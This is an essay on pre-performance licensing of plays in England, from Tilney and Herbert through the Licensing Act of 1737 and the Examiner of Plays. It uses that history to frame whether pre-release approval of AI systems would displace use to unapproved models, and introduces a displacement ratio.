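# Licensing plays before performance in England, and whether approving AI before release would push use to unlicensed channels

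## What is being compared, and what counts as displacement

From the late sixteenth century until 1968, with some gaps, actors in England needed an official's approval before they could perform a new play for a paying audience. The Master of the Revels, the officer in charge of court entertainments, read and licensed plays until 1737. After that, the power belonged by statute to the Lord Chamberlain, the senior officer of the royal household, whose Examiner of Plays read the plays. Between 1737 and 1843, Parliament also restricted spoken drama in London mostly to two authorised theatres. Players, managers and authors found ways round both rules.

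Lawyers and policy researchers now discuss a similar arrangement for artificial intelligence, in which an authority would have to clear a system before its developer could offer it to users. The United States already has something close to this. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, describes a "de facto" licensing system whose framework the government had not published by mid-October. One objection to such approval is that it would stop little use and would mostly push people towards systems that no authority had looked at. The long history of theatre licensing offers a way to test this claim about how much use would stop and how much would move. The test needs a measure of that movement, and it also has to specify which forms of licensing and approval it compares, because theatre licensing took more than one form and AI approval could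 take several.

### Approval before, punishment after

Prior licensing forbids anyone to perform or release a work until an official has approved it. The alternative is to let people publish first and then prosecute those who have broken the law. The jurist William Blackstone built his account of press freedom on this difference in 1769. Liberty of the press, he wrote, "consists in laying no previous restraints upon publications", and an author who published something criminal had to answer for it in court. He objected that licensing made one man the judge of every disputed point in learning, religion and government, in a passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Blackstone's Commentaries (1765-69) on Seditious Libel*.

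Blackstone's account of the older law is doubtful. Bird (2020), in *The Revolution in Freedoms of Press and Speech*, calls it only "the conventional view" that he summarised the common law faithfully, and Americans were already arguing about his accuracy in the early republic. The distinction is useful either way. It did not help playwrights, because Blackstone was writing about the press, and the Lord Chamberlain had already been licensing plays under statute for three decades.

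The argument for treating the stage like the press dates back to the passage of the licensing statute. In *Speech On The Licensing Bill*, Chesterfield told the House of Lords in 1737 that the courts could already punish a seditious or blasphemous play. If some recent offenders had escaped, he blamed a failure to prosecute rather than a gap in the law. His main objection was that one man would decide without appeal. Lord Annan raised the same grievance in a 1966 Lords debate, recorded in UK Parliament's *Theatre Censorship*, when he said of the playwright: "He is penalised for an offence before he has committed it".

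Theatre managers, however, had money at stake. In UK Parliament's *Theatres Bill*, the record of a 1968 debate, Lord Stow Hill reported that they wanted to keep the censor because with his licence they knew where they stood. The licence gave them less certainty than that, because England had both licensing and prosecution, and prosecutors could still bring common-law charges against a play that the Lord Chamberlain had passed.

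Officials cannot read everything that anyone might recite anywhere, so a licensing rule has to specify which performances need a licence. In 1737 the test was whether people acted "for hire, gain, or reward". This boundary matters for displacement because anyone outside it can perform a play without an official reading it first, whatever the play contains. A law that punishes content afterwards can reach further, because officials don't have to review harmless performances. When Parliament abolished the censorship, it made an obscene performance an offence "whether in public or private", with exceptions for rehearsals, recordings and domestic occasions in a private dwelling. Lord Stow Hill thought the new offence would undoubtedly cover theatre clubs, members-only venues that in practice had been outside the Lord Chamberlain's control.

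### Two controls on the stage

According to Johnson (2016), in *The Lord Chamberlain regrets*, the Crown had a permanent Master of the Revels from 1545, and the holder of that office was censoring plays by the reign of Elizabeth I. Parliament prohibited stage plays in 1642. When Charles II returned in 1660, he issued royal letters patent giving Thomas Killigrew and William Davenant a monopoly over theatre companies in London. By the 1720s managers were openly testing the Master's authority, and in 1737 Sir Robert Walpole's government passed the Licensing Act, partly because it was tired of Henry Fielding's satires. Parliament replaced the Act in 1843 and ended the censorship of plays in 1968.

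Those dates involve two separate controls, one over who could perform and where, and the other over which scripts they could perform. The table sets out both under the *Licensing Act* of 1737, the *Theatre Regulation Act* of 1843 and the *Theatres Act 1968*.

| Act | Who may perform, and where | Which scripts |
|---|---|---|
| 1737 | Holders of a royal patent or a Lord Chamberlain's licence, in Westminster or wherever the monarch is staying | Managers send each new play to the Lord Chamberlain 14 days ahead; he may forbid any play |
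| 1843 | Managers of other theatres may also obtain licences, from the Lord Chamberlain in London and from justices of the peace in most other places | Managers send each new play seven days ahead; the Lord Chamberlain may forbid any play to protect good manners, decorum or the public peace |
| 1968 | Local authorities license premises, but may not use the licence to control the nature of the plays | No official reads scripts in advance; the courts deal with offences afterwards |

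People often confuse the licensing of theatres with the licensing of plays, and as a result they usually misunderstand the Act of 1843. It largely ended the patent theatres' monopoly, but scripts were still read before performance for another 125 years. Theatres still needed a licence for their premises after censorship ended in 1968. Producers no longer had to submit scripts for approval, but they had to give the British Museum a copy of each new play within a month after its first performance.

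A company could also break one rule while keeping the other. Under the 1737 Act, actors who performed an old Shakespeare play for money at a house with no patent or licence were in the wrong place, but they had no new text to submit. Drury Lane had a patent, but it could still break the law by staging a new comedy that the Lord Chamberlain had refused. Any trade that the minor theatres (London houses without a patent) took from the patent theatres before 1843 is therefore mainly evidence about a monopoly, and much weaker evidence about what people do when an official refuses a text.

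### What an AI approval rule could examine

A generative AI model is a large set of trained numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to turn a user's request into text, images or code. An authority could examine the model itself before its developer releases it. It could examine a service, meaning the model together with the instructions, filters and account rules that surround it. Or it could require a check on each output, which in practice means an output filter, software that reads every response and can block it before the user sees it.

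Proposals for approving AI before release mostly concern models and services. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), an analysis of model licensing under American law, considers approval for training a model, releasing its weights, and providing access through an API, the interface other programs use to send it requests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise treats deployment as the release of a standalone model, an application or a service.

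The reading of plays does not closely resemble any of these. The Examiner read the words the audience would hear, and Lord Annan noted that the rules did not permit improvisation, since the Lord Chamberlain had to approve the text and even the stage directions beforehand. A generative model's output is not written in advance. An authority that tests a model before release can judge it only from a sample of its output, which is closer to licensing a theatre company than to reading its scripts. The output filter is closer to the Examiner because it checks the actual words before they reach the user, though no person reads them and the check has to finish while the user waits.

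How a model reaches its users determines whether a check can keep working after release. A hosted service runs a model on the provider's computers and lets people use it over the internet, so the provider can filter its answers or withdraw it. Withdrawal can be abrupt. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that two of the most capable American models became unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June, for reasons to do with the US government rather than technology or business. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Its developer cannot recall the copies, and users can leave out the output filter. An authority could therefore have some effect by refusing to approve an open-weight model before release, but compliance with a rule about outputs would depend on whoever was running the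 copy.

### Four results of a control

When a control is introduced, much of the activity it covers complies. From 1922 to 1938 the Lord Chamberlain licensed nearly 13,000 plays and refused fewer than 200, although he often required cuts. Some activity stops. Some moves to an unlicensed channel, as when a club theatre put on a play that the Lord Chamberlain had refused. Some moves to another medium. Lord Annan pointed out, for example, that television could show plays that were banned on the stage.

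Real cases do not always fit just one of these categories. Fielding never wrote for the theatre again after 1737, which could be counted as activity that stopped, but he became a novelist. The musical *Hair* could also be counted as stopped, since three managements submitted it in 1968 and the Lord Chamberlain refused it each time. But the control only delayed it by some months. As Johnson records, it opened in London on 27 September, the day after the new Act came into force.

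Displacement is the activity that moves to an uncontrolled channel because of the control, as opposed to the activity that stops. The displacement ratio gives it a size:

r = U / L

Here L is the fall in licensed activity and U is the rise in unlicensed activity, so total activity falls by L − U, which equals (1 − r)L. If r = 0, unlicensed activity has replaced none of the loss. If r = 0.4, it has replaced 40%. If r = 1, it has replaced all of the loss, so the control has moved activity to the unlicensed channel without changing the total. If r is above 1, total activity is higher than it would have been without the control.

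Chesterfield predicted something like that last possibility in 1737. The bill covered the acting of plays but not their printing. He said publishers would therefore print the refused plays, with the refusal in capital letters on the title page, and authors would write plays in order to have them refused. Anyone in the kingdom could then read for sixpence a satire that only a few could have seen acted, at half a crown or more. Whether this gives an r above 1 depends on what U includes. If U counts only unlicensed performances, r would be 0 even though the satire reached more people than before. Anyone who quotes a displacement ratio has to say whether it includes other media.

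U and L are both differences from a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the control. The year before the control is a poor substitute for that counterfactual. The number of London theatres had been rising steadily before 1737, according to Eighteenth Century Drama's *Background and Introduction of the Stage Licensing Act*. If that growth would have continued, the fall from the 1736 level understates L because it leaves out the theatres that never opened. Similarly, growth in unlicensed playing that would have happened anyway is not displacement and does not belong in U. The ratio also misses changes made reluctantly to comply, since a play that loses its best scene but opens on time adds nothing to L.

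### Why the unit matters

In an invented example, a control causes licensed performances to fall by 100, all in theatres with 1,000 seats. Unlicensed performances rise by 30, all in rooms with 200 seats. If we count performances, r = 30/100 = 0.30. If we count audience members instead, and every venue is full, the licensed theatres lose 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 and the unlicensed rooms gain 30 × 200 = 6,000, so r = 6,000/100,000 = 0.06.

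Both figures describe the same events. The second is a fifth of the first because the unlicensed room is a fifth of the size. In general, the ratio in seats equals the ratio in performances multiplied by the size of the unlicensed venue relative to the licensed one. Attendance also changes the ratio. If the big houses would have been half full while the small rooms sold out, r in spectators would be 6,000/50,000, or 0.12.

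Unlicensed channels for plays did tend to be small, which reduced authors' income. Lord Annan had heard that a dramatist whose play the Lord Chamberlain refused lost between £200 and £2,000, because the club theatre that took it was usually small and the play could not go on to the West End. Such a play counts as fully displaced if we measure productions, but only partly displaced if we measure royalties, because the dramatist never earned a good part of them.

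Which unit to use depends on what the control is for. An official who fears a riot should count the audience, while a minister who fears that one joke will spread may care about a single performance before 200 people who will repeat it. AI has at least as many possible units, including users, requests, and harmful outputs, and they can differ from one another more than seats and performances do. One download of an open-weight model may serve a hobbyist who tries it twice or a company with thousands of customers, so comparing downloads with lost subscriptions to a hosted service gives a number with no clear meaning. The people who move also may not be typical of those who used the licensed channel. If 6% of users leave for unapproved models, and those 6% include most of the people the rule was meant to stop, the displacement ratio would be low when measured in users but high when measured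 in harm.

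## How the Master of the Revels licensed plays, and how players avoided him

The first Masters of the Revels had no say over public acting. In 1581 Elizabeth I gave Edmund Tilney, who had been Master since 1579, a commission that he and his successors treated as their authority over the public stage. *The Dramatic Records of Sir Henry Herbert* (Adams, 1917) prints its two main clauses. The first let Tilney summon players and playwrights from anywhere in England, have them recite their plays to him, and "order and reform, authorise and put down" plays, players and playing places. The second let him imprison without bail anyone who refused, for as long as he thought the offence deserved.

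Neither clause states that every play needed a licence before performance, so Tilney added that rule himself. He told justices, mayors and constables that players could perform only what he had allowed, and that his signature at the end of a manuscript proved he had allowed it. The Privy Council still sometimes dealt with players without telling him, the Lord Chamberlain licensed some plays directly, and the City of London's Common Council kept claiming the right to control performances inside the City. But Adams thinks Tilney had won general recognition by the end of the century.

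### From manuscript to licensed copy

A company that had bought a new play took the manuscript, which it called the book, to the Master and paid his fee. He read it, marked the passages he wanted cut or changed, and wrote his licence after the last line. The company took the same manuscript back and had to perform the play as he had corrected it.

According to Egan's *Early Modern Play Manuscripts and their Licensing*, five manuscripts with a licence survive, all from between 1611 and 1635. In three of them, the Master or his deputy allowed the play only if the company observed his "reformations", meaning his cuts and corrections. Egan infers that the Master trusted the players to make these changes, since he would hardly have needed a conditional licence if he had expected to read the play again. The company did not need to hire a scribe, since two of the five manuscripts are in the playwright's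 own handwriting. One of these annoyed Sir Henry Herbert, who ran the office from 1623, and he told the company to bring him a fair copy next time.

Each actor learned his role from a separate manuscript, called his part, so a line the Master cut from the book could still be performed unless someone also cut it from the part. In October 1633 Herbert ordered the book-keeper of the King's Men, the leading company, to "purge ther parts, as I have the booke". He also wanted actors to wait until he had allowed the play before learning their parts, presumably because an actor who had memorised a line might say it even after he had cut it.

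Herbert mostly objected to oaths, obscenity, dangerous politics and attacks on living people. He struck a whole character out of Ben Jonson's *A Tale of a Tub* because the king's surveyor, Inigo Jones, took it as an insult. The boundaries were not clear even to him. In January 1634 Charles I went through William Davenant's *The Wits* with him and restored "faith" and "slight", which the king considered mere assertions. Herbert submitted, but noted in his office-book that he still thought they were oaths. This fits Dutton's view in *Mastering the Revels* that the Master used his own judgment within vaguely defined standards and was not the agent of a totally repressive government.

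### What a licence cost and what it was worth

Tilney charged 7 shillings a play, according to the accounts of the theatre owner Philip Henslowe. His successor, Sir George Buc, seems to have charged £1, or 20 shillings. Herbert began at £1 and from about 1632 charged £2 for a new play, nearly six times Tilney's fee. The script cost much more than the licence. In 1599 Henslowe paid Thomas Dekker £6 for *Old Fortunatus*, about 17 times Tilney's fee, and then paid extra for alterations.

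The fee was for reading the play, so a company refused a licence lost its money. When Herbert refused a play by Philip Massinger in January 1631, he recorded that "I had my fee notwithstandinge". In June 1642 he took £2 for a play that he then burned for its ribaldry. He usually relicensed an unchanged old play for free, but charged 10 shillings, and later £1, if the company had added scenes. Egan argues that this discouraged companies from revising plays for revival. The charge also gave them a reason to make small changes without telling him, and such changes would appear in his records only if somebody complained.

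Herbert had bought the post from his predecessor for £150 a year. At £1 a play, he would have needed to read 150 new plays a year to cover that, so he also depended on selling permissions for playhouses, touring companies, musicians, miscellaneous shows and acting during Lent. A Master would have ruined himself financially by closing the theatres, because his income came from licensing them. Ota's *Edmund Tilney and Dramatic Control in Renaissance England* similarly describes Tilney as more a sympathetic licenser than a repressive censor.

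The surviving records don't show how lenient the Masters were. Tilney's and Buc's office-books are lost. Herbert's survives only in extracts that two scholars copied in the late eighteenth century, so nobody can calculate what share of plays he refused. Egan points out that none of the five licensed manuscripts is a new play that was approved without trouble. A playwright who knew what Herbert disliked could also leave it out before he saw the play.

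Companies had good reasons to pay for a licence. Away from London, local magistrates could treat travelling actors as vagabonds, and from 1604 the law recognised only licences under royal authority, such as those the Master issued to touring companies. Town officials who did not want a performance often paid a licensed company to leave, as Leicester did seven times in 1622. Licences were valuable enough that people traded and forged them. In 1633 the mayor of Banbury arrested a company that had two licences, one with a forged date and the other bought from a pawnshop.

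A licence for a particular play also gave the company a defence if somebody powerful took offence, because the players could show that a royal officer had read and signed the text. Thomas Middleton's *A Game at Chess* tested that defence in 1624.

### Tilney and *Sir Thomas More*

The manuscript of *Sir Thomas More* is the only evidence of Tilney's actual practice, according to *Shakespeare's Censor, the Reformation, and the Book of Sir Thomas More* (2023). Anthony Munday wrote the play with several others, probably including Shakespeare. It follows More from his success as a sheriff of London, when he calms a riot against foreigners, to his execution after he refuses to sign articles sent by Henry VIII.

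Tilney wrote his main order in the margin of the first page, telling the players to "leave out the insurrection wholly and the cause thereof". They could start with More at the mayor's sessions and mention his part in ending the disturbance only in a short report. Anything else they did at their peril. Further on, he wrote "Mend this" beside a speech about popular discontent and struck out a long passage in which More refuses to sign.

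Greg (1911), in *The Book of Sir Thomas More*, thought that these demands ruined the play, because they removed the riot, which contained its best scenes, and More's refusal, without which the ending made no sense. He argued that the many revisions in the manuscript were not an attempt to satisfy Tilney, as earlier scholars had assumed, because the opening scene, which shows the cause of the riot, is unaltered, and somebody took the trouble to rewrite the riot itself. He concluded that the revisions were already there when Tilney read the play, and that the company then put it aside. An actor's name beside a minor role shows only that the company had begun casting.

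Some later editors think the play was revised after Tilney read it, perhaps several years later. If so, the company may have hoped to try again. Egan suggests that Tilney's note may have been a severe conditional licence, not a refusal. His detailed instructions make sense if he expected the players to carry them out unsupervised, though Egan admits this would have been remarkably trusting of him. None of these readings implies that the play was performed, with or without a licence, and no record of a performance survives. The company seems to have dropped the play instead of staging it without a licence.

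Massinger's refused play, by contrast, eventually reached the stage with a licence. Herbert objected to it in 1631 because it showed Philip II of Spain deposing Sebastian, king of Portugal, and England was then at peace with Spain. Massinger moved the story to the ancient world, and Herbert licensed it that May as *Believe as You List*. The refusal delayed the company by about four months. Whether a refused play could later get a licence therefore depended partly on how much of it the author could change. Massinger could give his deposed king another name and country, but a play about More could hardly leave out his disobedience.

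### *A Game at Chess*

Herbert licensed *A Game at Chess* on 12 June 1624. The King's Men opened it at the Globe on 5 August, while James I was away from London, and performed it nine days in a row, excluding Sunday. The characters are chess pieces. The White House stands for the English court and the Black House for Spain, and the plot draws on the trip Prince Charles and the Duke of Buckingham made to Madrid the year before to arrange a Spanish marriage. The villain, the Black Knight, represents Count Gondomar, a former Spanish ambassador to London.

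The play drew very large crowds. In letters quoted in Steveker's *English News Plays of the Early 1620s*, Gondomar's successor, Carlos Coloma, wrote that more than 3,000 people attended on the day with the smallest audience, and another witness saw people leaving "by scores" for lack of room. The Collation's *A Game at Chess* puts the total at 30,000 people, a seventh of London's population. That share is too high if some people went more than once, which seems likely for the most talked-about play in the city. A letter in Wagner's *New Allusions to a Game at Chesse* (1929) put the players' takings at £100 a day. At that rate they would have taken £900 over nine days, compared with Herbert's usual fee of £1.

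Coloma complained to the king on 7 August. The players kept performing for another week, until the Privy Council stopped them on James's instructions. The formal objection was that they had broken a royal rule against representing modern Christian kings on stage. The company presented its copy of the play, and on 21 August the Council recorded that Herbert had allowed it and signed the last page. Officials were also looking for Middleton. One letter-writer expected him to go to prison unless he could clear himself through the Master of the Revels, "who alowed of it". Middleton escaped serious punishment.

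The licence thus protected the people involved better than the play. The King's Men could not perform *A Game at Chess* again, and for a time they could not act at all, because the Council had barred them until further order. Herbert kept his post. According to the same letter-writer, the king, Charles and Buckingham were reluctant to forbid the play and had reportedly laughed at it.

Historians disagree about why Herbert passed the play. Darby's *The Black Knight's Festival Book* sets out two political explanations. Margot Heinemann argued in 1980 that a court faction under the Earl of Pembroke, Herbert's kinsman, pressed him to allow it. Jerzy Limon went further in 1986, arguing that its backers encouraged the play as propaganda for war with Spain. Another explanation is practical: much of the offence was not in the manuscript. The players had acquired some of Gondomar's clothes, and apparently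 his litter and special chair, so the audience recognised him as soon as he came on.

Herbert had the same difficulty with James Shirley's *The Ball* in 1632. After he licensed the text, the actors imitated several lords so closely that he wanted to forbid the play. The manager, Christopher Beeston, kept it going by promising to cut many of the things Herbert objected to. Costumes and mimicry cannot fully explain the licence of 1624, though. The White King and the Black King were in the script, and a courtier reading about a White Knight's visit to the Black House a few months after Charles came home could hardly have missed the point. Herbert more likely understood the play and thought it suited the new mood at court. He had misjudged how the Spanish ambassador would respond, or perhaps how far James would feel obliged to satisfy him.

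### Acting without the Master

The King's Men still broke the licensing rules after the scandal. In December 1624, four months after the Council closed them down, eleven of them had to sign a letter to Herbert apologising for acting *The Spanish Viceroy* without a licence and promising not to do it again. Herbert kept the letter and copied it into his office-book nine years later as a reminder of their "disorders". In 1640 the authorities jailed Beeston's son William, who had taken over his father's company, for putting on an unlicensed play.

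A less obvious method was to use an old licence. On the morning of 18 October 1633 Herbert heard complaints about John Fletcher's comedy *The Tamer Tamed*, which the King's Men were due to revive that afternoon, and he ordered them not to act it. They performed another play instead. He cut the offending passages and returned the book the following Monday. He then wrote that companies ought to bring him all their old plays, since earlier Masters had allowed poets more liberty than he did. Until then, a company that expected trouble over a new play could revive an old one that a more tolerant Master had passed.

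These cases are known because somebody complained or Herbert found out. His records don't include unlicensed performances that went unnoticed, or cut lines that actors restored without his knowledge, so we can't estimate how much playing the licensing system pushed into unlicensed channels in this period. London companies probably didn't move to unlicensed playing on a large scale, because the big playhouses were few, conspicuous and dependent on royal favour, and companies had to advertise to fill them. Small departures from a licensed text would have been much easier to hide.

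### The suburbs and the ban

The best-known move of theatre out of the City began before Tilney had his commission. In 1574 the City's Common Council ruled that people appointed by the mayor and aldermen had to read and allow any play before it was performed in the City, and that venues also needed approval. Two years later the Theatre opened in Shoreditch, beyond the City's jurisdiction, and the Curtain soon followed nearby. The crowds worried officials. The website Before Shakespeare, which covers the early playhouses, describes a quarrel in Shoreditch in the 1580s that grew until apprentices plotted to break into the prisons and free their friends.

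This looks like displacement, but it is hard to say how much of it the 1574 rule caused. A stage had stood at the Red Lion in Whitechapel, also outside the City, since 1567, and some inns inside the City continued to host plays into the 1590s. A large playhouse also needed a large, affordable site. The move was in any case a response to local regulation. It took the players away from the aldermen but not from the Master, whose commission of 1581 covered the whole country. Companies in Shoreditch, and later on the south bank of the Thames, brought him their scripts and paid his fees. The suburban playhouses are therefore evidence that performers will cross a boundary to reach a friendlier authority, but much weaker evidence of what they do when the only licenser refuses a play.

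After Parliament banned stage plays in 1642, Herbert closed his office and joined the king's side in the Civil War, leaving no one to license plays. Some actors continued illegally at the Red Bull, Salisbury Court and other playhouses. Parliament responded in 1648 by ordering magistrates to pull down stages, whip actors and fine spectators five shillings each. On 1 January 1649, soldiers raided several playhouses and carried off actors and costumes.

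Performers changed what they played as well as where they played it. They took short comic pieces, called drolls, from familiar plays, including the scenes of Bottom the weaver from *A Midsummer Night's Dream* and the gravediggers from *Hamlet*. A droll needed few actors and little scenery, and performers could slip it into a programme of rope-dancing. In 1656 Davenant took a more respectable route by presenting *The Siege of Rhodes* as a musical entertainment, which the government tolerated. Acting either had not died out or revived very quickly, since the London Stage Database lists three companies at work in August 1660, barely three months after Charles II's return.

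The ban is a poor test of licensing because it left actors no lawful way to work. Under Herbert, a company that could not perform *The Tamer Tamed* performed something else and kept its audience, whereas an actor in 1650 had to break the law or find another trade. Illegal performances should therefore be more common, relative to the number of people with a reason to perform, under a total ban than under a licenser who approves most of the plays he reads. Nobody counted the illegal performances, so there is no figure even for the ban.

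### Rival claims after 1660

Herbert reopened his office at the Restoration and demanded his old powers. But when Charles II gave Killigrew and Davenant their monopoly, he also told them to remove profanity from old plays. This in effect gave part of Herbert's job to the men he expected to supervise. Herbert protested against the grant and sued Davenant and his leading actor, Thomas Betterton. He came to terms with Killigrew, who promised to pay the costs of Herbert's suit against the players. Herbert recovered his fees of £2 for a new play and £1 for an old one, but in Adams's judgment he never fully restored the office's former powers.

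Scales argues in *The Battle of the Stages* (2002) that English theatre between 1660 and the 1880s gained strength by finding ways round the restrictions on it. That description is a little misleading for the 1660s. Killigrew and Davenant had a competing grant from the same king, and were not hiding from the Master or exploiting a gap in his commission. They wanted fewer rivals as much as they wanted less supervision.

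When Herbert died in 1673, Killigrew succeeded him as Master, and Killigrew's son Charles later held the post for nearly fifty years. Both men had interests in a patent company, so the censor now had a stake in a business whose plays he read. The arrangement broke down after 1715, when George I gave Sir Richard Steele a new patent for Drury Lane. Its managers took this to mean they could judge their own plays, and they stopped submitting scripts. When the Master still asked for his 40 shillings, they sent the actor Colley Cibber, who was one of the managers, to see him. Cibber recalled in his autobiography that he politely offered to pay if the Master could show a warrant for his claim. The Master had none, and Drury Lane paid him no more fees.

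Other managers tried similar arguments in the 1720s, using what Eighteenth Century Drama describes as loopholes and precedent. The Master's authority rested on royal grants and long custom, so a theatre with a newer royal grant could claim to be exempt. The largest theatre in the country stopped asking for permission and openly performed without it for about twenty years, until the Licensing Act of 1737. It did not have to leave London or disguise its plays.

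## What the Licensing Act of 1737 required

By the 1720s the Master of the Revels could not collect his fee from a theatre with a royal patent, and in the next decade the king had trouble closing a theatre that had none. The Lord Mayor objected to Thomas Odell's new playhouse in Goodman's Fields, just east of the City, and on 28 April 1730 George II approved a petition to shut it. Odell appealed to the king in person the next day and failed, but reopened on 11 May. According to *The London Stage*, the printed calendar of performances behind the London Stage Database, Londoners generally thought Odell was acting without permission, and his successor, Henry Giffard, certainly was. Several eminent lawyers had reportedly told Odell that he had "a Right by the Law of the Land" to give plays.

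Londoners often doubted whether the royal prerogative applied to theatre managers who had never held a privilege from the Crown, and an Act of Parliament would settle the question.

### Why Parliament acted

People worried about the number of theatres before they worried about Fielding's best-known political satires. Early in 1735 someone announced another playhouse, near St Paul's Cathedral, and the MP Sir John Barnard brought in a bill to limit London to two theatres. Giffard published broadsides against the bill, and Parliament rejected it. Two years later, according to the calendar's *Season of 1736-1737*, Londoners could often choose between plays or operas at five theatres on the same night.

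One of those houses was the Haymarket, where Fielding's company mocked Walpole's government before large audiences. *Pasquin* appeared in 1736, and *The Historical Register* and *Eurydice Hiss'd* followed in 1737. Eighteenth-century writers, starting with Colley Cibber, blamed the Act mainly on these plays. Eighteenth Century Drama gives a longer list of causes, including competition between theatres, fear of disorder, and an old worry that plays corrupted the public. Almost everyone wanted some regulation. Even Chesterfield, who led the attack on the bill, thought *Pasquin* should have given the greatest offence. Parliament was probably willing to restrict the theatres because of their growth, and Walpole was probably in such a hurry because of the satires.

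Walpole's opportunity was a farce called *The Golden Rump*. Someone brought it to Giffard, who had by then moved to the theatre in Lincoln's Inn Fields. Giffard decided it was a libel on the government and handed it to a member of the administration. A speaker in an 1830 Commons debate, reported in Hansard, said that Walpole then read the strongest passages aloud to the House. No theatre ever staged the play, although some popular accounts say one did. That claim may come from confusion with a prose satire, "The Vision of the Golden Rump". A newspaper had printed the satire in March, and *A new miscellany for the year 1737* reprinted it alongside Chesterfield's speech.

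The Commons ordered the bill on 20 May 1737 and passed it on 1 June. The Lords finished with it by 8 June, the king assented on the 21st, and it took effect on the 24th.

Chesterfield thought that *The Golden Rump* was an argument against the bill, because a manager had received a seditious play and suppressed it himself under the existing law. He complained that one man would decide without appeal, and predicted that a licensed stage would still be political, but only on the court's side. He gave the example of Dryden, who under Charles II had ridiculed the king's opponents while nobody could answer him from the stage. He also doubted that reading scripts would stop satire, because an audience could find an insult that neither the author nor the actor had intended. This had happened in ancient Rome, where the audience applied a line from an old play to Pompey and made the actor repeat it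 again and again.

He also argued that wit was often an author's only property and that the bill would tax it. An author who needed to sell a play to eat would first have to leave it with an official for 14 days, and might get it back as "prohibited goods". Under the Act as passed, however, managers sent in the scripts, so an author had to find a buyer first, and a manager who feared that the official would refuse a play could decline it.

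### The clauses

Formally, the Act amended a vagrancy law from Queen Anne's reign that had listed actors with fencers and bear-keepers as rogues and vagabonds. Section I applied that label to anyone who acted for pay without a royal patent or a licence from the Lord Chamberlain, unless they had a legal settlement in the place, meaning that they belonged to the parish and could claim poor relief there. Because this exempted settled actors, section II added a £50 fine for every unauthorised performer, with or without a settlement. Anyone who paid the fine avoided the punishments for vagrancy.

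The £50 fine applied to each person for each offence, so ten actors would owe £500 for one night. Chesterfield had put the price of seeing a play at half a crown or more, so one actor's fine equalled the price of 400 seats at half a crown.

Section III required managers to send in new plays 14 days before performance, as well as any new scene, prologue or epilogue for an old play. With the copy, the manager had to send a signed note of where and when the company meant to perform. Section IV let the Lord Chamberlain forbid plays "as often as he shall think fit". It set no criteria for his decisions and did not require him to give reasons.

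Under these sections, a manager could perform a new play without a licence if he had sent the copy, waited 14 days and heard nothing. In practice the officials treated their power to forbid plays as a power to license them, and by 1770 they were marking a rejected script "Thought unfit to be licenced".

Under section IV, if a company performed a new play without submitting it or defied a prohibition, each offender owed £50 and the theatre lost its patent or licence. Losing the patent was a much larger penalty than the fine for Drury Lane and Covent Garden, since their whole business depended on it. An unlicensed company had no patent to lose, so the Act threatened managers who were already authorised more than anyone else.

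Because section V confined authorised playing to Westminster and wherever the monarch was then residing, the Lord Chamberlain could not have licensed Goodman's Fields, and no official could license professional actors in Bristol or York. London's limit of two theatres came from who held the patents and whom the Lord Chamberlain chose to license, not from the wording of the Act.

Justices of the peace could enforce the Act without a police force. Under section VI, two justices could convict on the oath of one credible witness. They could order the sale of the offender's goods to pay the fine and, if the goods did not cover it, send him to hard labour or gaol for up to six months. Half of each fine went to the informer and half to the poor of the parish. A rival manager or a dismissed stagehand could therefore earn £25 for each actor he helped to convict, if the prosecution began within six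 months of the offence.

### Two limits in the wording

The Act's fines for acting applied only to performances "for hire, gain, or reward". Members of Parliament evidently expected people to exploit this limit, because section VII counted any performance in a place that sold wine, ale, beer or other liquor as one for gain. A tavern could not avoid the fines by letting customers watch a play for free and making its money on the beer. But the section covered only places that sold drink, not a manager who charged for something else and presented the play as free.

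The requirement also applied only to "new" plays, so old ones did not have to be submitted. The Lord Chamberlain could still forbid a revival, but old plays carried less risk for managers, who did not have to wait 14 days or pay an author for a play they might be unable to use.

Even for a new play, the copy contained only the words, so actors could add insults that were not in it, as Herbert had found with the chair and clothes of the Spanish ambassador. An essay in *The Censorship of Eighteenth-Century Theatre* (2023) argues that mimicry of real people seems, if anything, to have become more common on the British stage after 1737.

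### How the Examiner worked

The Act did not mention an Examiner of Plays. The first script in the surviving collection is Hildebrand Jacob's *The Nest of Plays*, which Covent Garden's manager, John Rich, sent in on 27 December 1737 and opened on 25 January. The first Examiner, William Chetwynd, did not take office until 10 March, according to the Online Archive of California's *John Larpent Plays*. He left nearly all the work to deputies. The first, Thomas Odell, had reopened Goodman's Fields eight years earlier against the king's wishes.

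Examiners had little guidance. Eighteenth Century Drama's *The Role of the Censor in the Regulation of the Eighteenth-Century Stage* describes John Larpent, who held the post from 1778 until his death in 1824, working closely with his wife, Anna Margaretta, and changing or stopping whatever they disliked. A refused play could still be licensed later. Charles Macklin submitted *The Man of the World*, a satire on political corruption, in August 1770, and the office refused it. He tried again in 1779 with a letter saying he only wanted to ridicule the prejudices of the English and the Scots against each other. Larpent cut and rewrote several passages. After more changes, Macklin got his licence in 1781, and Covent Garden performed the play that May.

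After 1843 the Examiner's fee for reading a play was one guinea for a one-act play and two for anything longer. Johnson explains that the Examiner received these fees instead of a salary, so his income, like Herbert's, came from the trade he controlled. He did not have to give his reasons in a formal report until 1911. In 1909 a parliamentary committee questioned George Redford, who was then the Examiner. *Art and Censorship*, a newspaper article from that year, called his lack of a general rule the inquiry's first sensation.

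The committee proposed that the Lord Chamberlain should license a play unless it was indecent, contained offensive personal remarks, showed a living or recently dead person in an invidious way, offended religious reverence, encouraged crime or vice, endangered relations with a foreign power, or was likely to cause a breach of the peace. Parliament never adopted this list, but Lord Chamberlains used it until licensing ended, often more strictly than the committee had suggested. They banned living people as characters, even in friendly portraits, and any biblical figure, even in reverent plays. For nude tableaux, in which the performers had to stand still, the office asked for photographs of the poses, and some of these survive with "YES" or "NO" written on them.

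Lord Sandhurst, then Lord Chamberlain, described the procedure in a debate reported in Hansard (1912). A reader wrote a synopsis and marked what he objected to. The Lord Chamberlain looked at the play, and difficult cases went to an advisory committee, which included two lawyers, a professor of literature and a retired actor-manager. Each member read the script and wrote down an opinion, but the committee hardly ever met. Authors could not argue their case before it, but they could write to the Lord Chamberlain or go to see him. If they agreed to change the offending lines, he issued the licence. If they did not, he could license the play on condition that the company left those lines out, or refuse it.

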